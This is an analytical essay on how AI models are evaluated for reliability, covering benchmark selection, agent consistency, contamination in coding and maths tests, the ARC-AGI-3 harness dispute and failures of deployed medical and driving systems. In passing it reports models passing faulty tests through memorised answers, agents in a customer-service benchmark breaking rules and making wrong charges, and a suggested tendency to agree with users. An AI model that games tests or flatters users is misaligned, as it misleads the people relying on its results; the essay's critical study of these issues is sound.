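The exam doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because its original questions were chosen partly for their difficulty to models. In May and June 2026, five models each answered every candidate question four times. A question was kept only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and reviewers judged that a failure would look absurd.

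A single unlucky answer was therefore enough to let a question in. If each model gets a question wrong 1% of the time, there is an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 answers. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" by leading models over the previous six months. Any comparison that starts with the models used in the selection will overstate progress, because some of the errors that let questions in were bad luck and wouldn't recur even if the models stayed the same.

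Google also makes some of the models it tested. It kept 432 of the prompts private, which prevents other developers from training on them but requires outsiders to trust Google's handling of them. However, two OpenAI models came first in the published ranking. The way questions were chosen may even have helped OpenAI, because two of the five models used to choose them came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. A question that exposed a weakness specific to Google's models therefore had twice as many chances of being selected as one that exposed a weakness specific to OpenAI's.

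People found the questions easy but not trivial. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The best models scored higher on single prompts, but their scores cover the variants as well as the original questions. Because each person made only one attempt, we can't tell how often people would get 16 answers right in a row, or use the raters as a benchmark for consistency. But the questions are within most people's ability, so ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain most of the models' errors.

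### Agents that repeat a task

Each exam question requires one answer, but an agent takes many steps, such as searching a database, reading the result and issuing a refund. Small differences between runs can add up over these steps. If two runs have a 98% chance of matching at each step, they have a 67% chance of matching throughout a 20-step task.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures agents on four dimensions with twelve metrics. The researchers tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 18 months. They used GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, and TauBench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, and they also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. The findings in the table come from *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan.

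| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and costs in repeated runs | Outcome consistency between 30% and 75% |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after faults, format changes or rewording | Most models coped with technical faults but did substantially worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success | On one benchmark, most models couldn't tell their successes from their failures better than chance |
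| Safety | Broken rules and the severity of the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges remained common |

Accuracy rose substantially over the 18 months, but reliability improved only modestly. The later conference version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusion.

The way the researchers define outcome consistency affects how to interpret this. In the February 2026 preprint, the score for one task is

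1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

where p is the share of runs that succeed and s² is the sample variance of the outcomes, with each success counted as 1 and each failure as 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If all five runs succeed or all five fail, s² is zero and the score is 1. With any mixture, s² is exactly 1.25 times p(1 − p), so the formula gives −0.25 whether the agent succeeds in one run or four. The preprint states that scores lie between 0 and 1, so a mixed task presumably counts as zero. Outcome consistency is then simply the share of tasks on which every run ended the same way.

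An agent can become more accurate but less consistent. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and always fails the rest, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 100%. A new version still solves the easy half and now solves each hard task half the time. Accuracy rises to 75%, but five runs on a hard task all end the same way only 6% of the time, so consistency falls to 53%. If agents typically pass through such a stage as they learn a task, consistency will temporarily lag behind accuracy even if nothing is wrong with their development, then rise again once they solve the hard tasks nearly every time.

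Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons they might be wrong. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running the experiments. Another is that high accuracy might make reliability less important. They reply that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Over 1,000 independent tasks, an agent with 99.9% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, while one with 99.999% accuracy has a 99% chance.

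Their third reason is that reliability may be improving slowly only in comparison with accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. The researchers don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, but they haven't shown that with data.

The study doesn't vary the agents' training data, but larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, which suggests that missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. The researchers connect this result with the larger models' wider range of behaviour. For example, a model that has learned three ways to look up an order can use a different one each time.

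### The same hypothesis, ten times

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by a Washington State University researcher, received wide press coverage for its finding that ChatGPT is inconsistent. The team collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each one was true or false, using the identical prompt ten times. They tested GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. These were free or small models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of either year.

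| Result | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on hypotheses that the research did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| All ten answers right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All ten answers wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| All ten answers the same | 80.2% | 86.8% |

GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, so its answer changed on about 13%. SciTechDaily reported that ChatGPT was consistent in only about 73% of cases, but that figure counts only the hypotheses it got right all ten times. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek recalls several cases in which the answers split into five "true" and five "false". But of the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got wrong at least once, it got more than half wrong every time.

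To be that consistent, the model must favour one answer very strongly on most hypotheses. If it gave its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, ten runs would all agree only 35% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at a probability of 0.99.

The accuracy figures look less impressive next to a program that always answers "true". Let s be the share of hypotheses that the original research supported, and a the model's accuracy on those. For GPT-5 mini,

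0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

Since a can't exceed 1, s must be at least 0.636/0.836, or 76%. A program that always answered "true" would therefore score at least 76%, with perfect consistency. If GPT-5 mini rejected even 5% of the supported hypotheses, the program would have scored higher.

Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for chance and arrive at 60%, on the assumption that random guessing gets half the answers right:

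(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

They attribute this adjustment to Cohen's kappa, but Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each answer actually occurs. Here at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported and the model said "true" most of the time, so its answers would often be correct by chance. If 76% were supported, chance agreement is 74% and kappa is 0.23. If more were supported, kappa is lower. The study therefore overstates how well ChatGPT could distinguish supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

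ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true" could also explain a result that the researchers attribute to weak reasoning. ChatGPT did best on hypotheses about mediation, where one thing affects another through a third, and worst on those about moderation, where the strength of an effect depends on circumstances. If moderation hypotheses fail more often in published research, a model that nearly always answers "true" will do worse on them however well it reasons. The researchers could check this by comparing accuracy on supported and unsupported hypotheses within each type.

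The researchers acknowledge that the answer key has limits too. A study may support a false hypothesis or fail to support a true one. Some of the articles may have been in the training data, so a model may answer correctly from memory.

The preference for "true" may come from accurate data. In this sample, the articles supported at least three quarters of their hypotheses, and a model trained on similar articles would learn that published hypotheses are usually supported. Post-training could produce the same preference by rewarding answers that agree with the user. OpenAI could help separate these explanations by testing the same model on the 719 hypotheses before and after post-training.

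## Tests on problems unlike the training data

Outsiders can't check which of those marketing articles were in ChatGPT's training data. The same difficulty affects nearly every test of a commercial model, because developers keep their vast training collections secret. Unlike researchers who train small models from scratch, testers have to infer which problems are new to the model.

Testers try to find problems that are likely to be new to the model by altering a known problem, inventing a new kind of problem, or using material written after the model's training ended. None of these guarantees that a problem is out of distribution. The method that solved the original problem may still solve the altered one, an invented problem may resemble puzzles in the training data, and a new document may repeat old facts.

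### When the answers are in the training data

An audit by OpenAI shows why testers can't simply reuse published problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a bug report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its repair. The original repairs are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns to try to make them recall it. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

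The audit doesn't measure how many points this added to any model's score, but the effect can be large enough to mislead. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the problems on its own and has memorised a random 20% of them. It would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. On fresh problems of equal difficulty it would score 70%, an apparent drop of six points.

Faulty tests, by contrast, lower scores. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers on each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many of the hidden tests required details that the bug report didn't mention, such as a specific function name, and others checked for extra features. If none of the flawed problems could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge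 could score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. The benchmark's tests may therefore reject correct repairs and accept solutions that rely on memorized details.

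OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Altering a problem removes the benefit of memorising its answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models.

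| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The widely discussed results from changing names and numbers are the weakest part of the evidence. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the 50 scores on new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as an explanation. But with only 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The researchers concede that the differences are not significant under a statistical test their critics proposed. The 21 models are also not independent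 evidence, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would have done better on them.

The researchers also stress how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, but its scores varied no more than chance would produce. If a model had an independent 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and Gemma's was 3.0. The variation still shows that new names and numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the researchers used greedy decoding for this model, which rules out random sampling as the cause.

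The irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more than sampling error could explain. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained only questions in which every detail was needed. If so, a model could learn from accurate but incomplete data to use every number it is given, a shortcut that works for most textbook exercises but fails here.

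GSM-Symbolic also doubts that more training data would help. After fine-tuning on 10,000 questions with one extra condition, Phi-3.5 improved slightly on such questions but got worse on those with two. However, o1-preview scored between 92.7% and 95.4% at every level of difficulty, so even in 2024 not all language models became less accurate as conditions were added. It still lost 15 points when the questions included irrelevant details. These models are all long out of date, and their scores don't show how current models would perform.

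### Small edits that require a new method

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution unchanged. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 competition problems in two ways. The simple edits changed the answer but kept the method. The hard edits changed only slightly more text, but the original method no longer worked.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
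|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did much worse after the hard edits. Most of that drop could be because the edited problems are harder, as the researchers intended. To find out how often models failed because they used the old method, the researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors and 20 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. The percentages are very rough because the samples are so small.

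In one problem, three of ten people at a round table are to give presentations. The original task is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited version puts the presenters in order, and the task is to find the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of those it treated the new question as the old one and answered 1/12.

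The study also allows a cleaner test of memorisation, because the original collection has a published training set and a separate test set. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% after simple edits. On the test set, it scored 5% before the edits and 8% after. It had evidently memorised many training problems without learning how to solve them. o1-mini scored 94% on the training problems before the edits and 93% after, so memorised answers can't account for its success with the originals. A weak model and a strong one may therefore have similar training data but depend on it in different ways.

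### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A tester can also make a familiar puzzle longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the shortest solutions take 127 and 255 moves.

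Critics suspected that the models failed because they had reached the limit on answer length. The Apple researchers reply that the models failed well within that limit and made their first wrong move early, typically within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves in puzzles with about ten disks. The researchers also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, where length might have been the problem.

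This answers the objection about room, but a model that uses the right method and occasionally slips would also make early errors. Suppose it has a 1% chance of an error at each move. It will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% of those with seven, 8% of those with eight and almost none with ten. In any solution longer than 69 moves, it has a 50% chance of making an error within the first 69. Accuracy can therefore collapse without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. However, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, found that the models wrote much less once the puzzle was too hard for them, which occasional slips don't explain.

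*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi, instead of the full list of moves. Several of the same models did this with very high accuracy for 15 disks, a puzzle that takes 32,767 moves. The test was preliminary, and the models may have succeeded only because the right program was in their training data. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so they had probably trained on many programs that solve it, which limits what the result shows about unfamiliar problems.

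Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, where groups of people cross a river in a small boat, had a plainer fault. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some of the starting positions had no solution, so failing to solve them doesn't show a weakness in the model.

The original finding now shows only that models in 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure by hand. This is weak evidence that they fail on unfamiliar problems, because the puzzle was famous and its rule never changed. Only the length was new, as in the experiments with models trained on strings of a fixed number of letters.

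### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to make every problem new. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that scores on the first version, released in 2019, stayed below 20% until 2024.

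The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at release, plain language models scored zero and reasoning systems scored in the single digits, although each task had been solved by at least two people. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% that May. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out from the screen what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent exploring (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). For each level, the scoring program compares that number with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. It then averages the results over levels and games.

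The human score of 100% often quoted for the test means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.26%, later revised to 0.5%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

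### How much depends on the harness

The model plays each game through a harness, the software that passes it the screen and sends its chosen action back to the game. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again at each move, using only a list of recent moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

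ARC Prize answered that its scores deliberately exclude settings specific to one provider, so that comparisons are fair, as The Decoder reported. It has since decided to publish both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for games that it keeps unpublished:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
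| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning, scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a widely circulated comparison that TNW had made itself, because the two figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two models released in the same year.

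Some of the early failures on unfamiliar games therefore occurred because the software around the model caused it to keep losing information about the game. Training data can't explain the difference between the two harnesses, since both used the same trained model. The 7.8% score partly reflected this memory loss, so it wasn't proof that the model couldn't learn anything new.

Other harnesses may have similar effects. Strands Agents, which makes one, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own software, but this is a vendor's figure, and a harness can contain help from its designers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related warning from independent researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That doesn't seem to describe the 99.9% well, because OpenAI's features, as ARC Prize describes them, change what the model can remember without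 giving it any information about the games.

### Practice or generalisation

ARC Prize does not publish the games behind these scores, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. But 25 demonstration games are public, and a developer could produce thousands more in the same style and train a model on them. That model would have practised on games similar to the test without seeing any leaked answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the earlier puzzles, already warned of this problem. It describes the reasoning of leading models as limited by the coverage of their knowledge, and says this has led to new forms of contamination.

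On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. The gap is weak evidence that familiarity with the public games helped, but those games may just be easier.

Astra's play is better evidence that it worked out the rules of each game. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself compact notes in its own notation, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who never finished a level, which probably makes it harder to beat. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games they solved. It now acknowledges that this was wrong for the leading models.

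Astra's efficient play rules out blind trial and error, but the model may have learned to explore by practising on similar games. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games also explores a new one efficiently. If so, Astra has generalised from those games to new ones, but how far that skill extends is unknown. Only OpenAI could investigate this, by training a model without any puzzle games and giving it the same test.

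The survey of the ARC series describes some systems that do all their learning about a puzzle while solving it, by training on that puzzle's own examples. These systems can outperform models with large-scale pre-training. Their success depends much less on what a large corpus covers.

If a problem was created after a model's training data ends, its answers cannot have leaked into that data. OpenAI's article cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ends. This is a single success, and the model could have learned much of the strategy from discussions of the original game. The protection is also temporary, because once people write about a new game, later models can train on what they wrote. In the same way, fixes from open-source projects ended up in the training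 data of models that SWE-bench Verified was supposed to test.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games it uses as tests have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike questions about a tenant's lease.

### Whether networks can go beyond their data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the late 1990s that the architecture of neural networks makes them unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In his view they interpolate, meaning they do well on inputs that fall among their training examples and fail on inputs outside them. One of his illustrations is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given 1111, a person who has seen the training examples will usually answer 1111, but the network answers 1110.

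Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the signal its connection carries. The last input digit is always 0 in the training examples, so the weights on its connections never change, while the network learns to output 0 for that digit every time. The rules "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" fit the examples equally well, but this network always ends up with the second. Marcus concludes that a system needs built-in operations on variables, such as "copy x, whatever x is".

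Marcus's explanation and the data explanation predict the same failure but suggest different remedies. Adding a few odd numbers to the training data would fix this network. Marcus can reply that a person doesn't need such examples, and that no one can anticipate every gap in the data. But a network that applied the same weights to every digit would also copy 1111 correctly after training on even numbers alone. Architecture therefore matters here, though the solution needn't involve symbols.

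The subtracted kiwis and the answer of 1/12 fit his argument well, because in both cases the model applied a familiar procedure to a question that only looked familiar. Astra's results are much harder to reconcile with it. Within six months, the best score on unpublished games without instructions rose from 0.5% to 62.7% on a harness that let the model keep only its own notes. His argument could still hold if Astra's training data included games close enough to interpolate between, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and if every success is counted as interpolation, the argument no longer predicts any failures. If interpolation includes working out the goal and rules of a new game by playing it, it includes much of what people mean by learning.

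Astra's play can also be read in a way more favorable to Marcus, who has long said that intelligent systems need to manipulate symbols. The model did well partly by writing symbols, with names for objects and explicit rules for moving them. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a new set of programs for each game, including a maze solver and a tool that checked its predictions against the screen. Astra manipulates symbols in text and code that it generates itself. Whether that confirms or refutes Marcus's view depends on whether he requires the symbols to be part of the architecture.

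## Failures of deployed systems

ARC Prize chooses how its games differ from familiar ones, but nobody plans how inputs change in hospitals or on roads, and people often discover those changes only after something goes wrong. A deployed system's failure supports the explanation that incomplete and noisy data make models unreliable if the inputs differed from the training data and that difference caused the failure, but few reported cases establish both.

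### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that learned to identify hospitals. The study is unusually informative because it included X-rays from both the hospitals that supplied the training data and new ones. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

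| Training scans | New scans from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, but it still got the highest score in Indiana. Its score of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined scans was misleading. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans but only 1.2% of NIH's, so a program that ranked scans by hospital alone scored 0.861. On each hospital's scans separately, the joint network scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. Nearly all the apparent gain from pooling the data came from telling the hospitals apart, which did not help in Indiana.

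Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. To test whether pneumonia detectors use this information, Zech and colleagues built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied between groups.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
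|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that a spurious correlation in the training data raised the ordinary test scores. The evidence that it also lowered the scores in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 Indiana scans showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The networks were research models that no hospital was using.

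### A sepsis alarm in use

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records company Epic Systems released in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is a logistic regression, which computes a risk from a weighted sum of facts about the patient, not a neural network. It can therefore show how a trained model fails in a new setting, but not whether neural networks are especially prone to this.

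Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts for 18% of the hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

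The change of hospital is only one possible reason for this drop. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores from after a clinician had acted. The two results therefore measure different things, and Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. If billing codes consistently miss certain kinds of patient, they also introduce systematic noise, which would be a fault in the training data rather than a distribution shift.

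A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), used one definition of sepsis across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so differences in how researchers define sepsis can't explain all of that variation.

Epic's second version did better at all four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had changed the type of model and addressed problems with the original labels, and each health system had further trained the new version on its own past patients. The improvement fits the data explanation, but it is unclear from the study how much of it came from the local data. The alarms remained unreliable. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

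Even with local training, the new version did better at some health systems than at others. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins after admission is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. To illustrate the possible effect with invented figures, suppose that at every health system the model had an AUC of 0.95 for cases that began in the emergency department and 0.75 for later ones, both compared with the same patients without sepsis. The overall AUC at each system would then be the average of the two, weighted by the share of each kind of case.

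| Health system | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUC expected from the mix | AUC measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 38.9% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 44.2% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Emory | 71.5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 60.3% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The mix of cases alone could produce most of this variation, though not MetroHealth's score. So a model can do worse at a new hospital because more of the cases there are difficult, even if the training data represented every kind of case well.

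The model's alerts may also have affected its measured accuracy. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because clinicians responded to them. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the new version came into use, which suggests that this effect was small.

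### Recent tests of medical networks

A neural network doesn't always become less accurate at a new hospital. *External validation of a top-ranked model* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that detects blood clots in the lung arteries. The network had come second in a 2020 competition that provided 9,446 CT scans for training. On scans from 1,038 patients in Dresden, its AUC was 0.94, compared with the 0.89 its developer had reported. The Dresden scans had thinner slices than the competition scans, but this known shift didn't visibly reduce accuracy. But the researchers had left out patients with ambiguous radiology reports, which may have made the test easier.

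The network missed none of the 136 patients with clots in the main arteries, 18% of the 303 with clots in medium-sized branches, and 63% of the 72 with clots only in the smallest branches. It still did much better than chance on this last group, flagging 27 of the 72, compared with 17 of the 527 patients with no recorded clot. The study's AUC for the group is only 0.48, about what guessing would give, because it compares these patients' scores with everyone else's, including those of patients with large clots, who should score higher.

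Hahlbohm and colleagues suggest that the network missed small clots because its developer hadn't trained it specifically to find them. That would be a gap in the training data, but small clots are also hard to see, and the researchers did not retrain the network on more of them to separate the two explanations. The reference diagnoses also contained errors. When the researchers rechecked the 17 apparent false alarms, they found that five of the patients did have clots.

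The drop in performance varies widely between studies. Hahlbohm and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which 81% of radiology algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, newer networks lost only 0.009 to 0.027 on X-rays from other institutions. But a skin cancer network in *NeuroPlast*, trained on images from Vienna, detected 45.2% of melanomas in Vienna images and only 18.6% in images from Barcelona. None of these comparisons isolates the cause, since patients, equipment and labelling may differ between institutions.

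### Members of the public with a chatbot

Chatbot users write the inputs themselves. In an Oxford-led randomised study, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest formed a control group. According to the summary in the revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), the models did well on their own, but participants who used them were no better than the control group at choosing appropriate care and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

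Bean and colleagues found that users and models exchanged incomplete information, and that users had difficulty using the models' suggestions. Together, these problems can make users much less accurate than the model alone. Suppose that users mention the decisive symptom 70% of the time, that the model names the right condition 95% of the time when it is told that symptom and never when it isn't, and that users accept a correct suggestion 60% of the time. Only 40% of users would end up with the right answer, although the model would get 95% of complete descriptions right.

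The users' questions left out facts included in the complete scenarios, but it isn't known whether the questions differed from the training data. Vague questions about symptoms are common on the web, so these may not be out of distribution. Training on better medical texts wouldn't supply a symptom that the user leaves out. Different post-training might teach the model to ask for more details before answering, and a lack of such examples would be a gap in the training data. Adding the missing facts to the users' messages would show how much of the difference in performance came from incomplete questions and how much from the way users handled the answers. Tests that only reword exam questions can't reveal this problem, because every version includes all the facts.

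Unskilled questioning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues of 50 physicians, described in the same summary, those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources. The model again did well on its own. Physicians presumably know which symptoms to mention, so those in the trial may have had difficulty using the model's answers.

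### Driverless cars and school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

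Waymo traces the fault to a software release that reached most of the cars in mid-September. The cars were already designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it could now classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus and move it. In November, Waymo installed an update that prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way.

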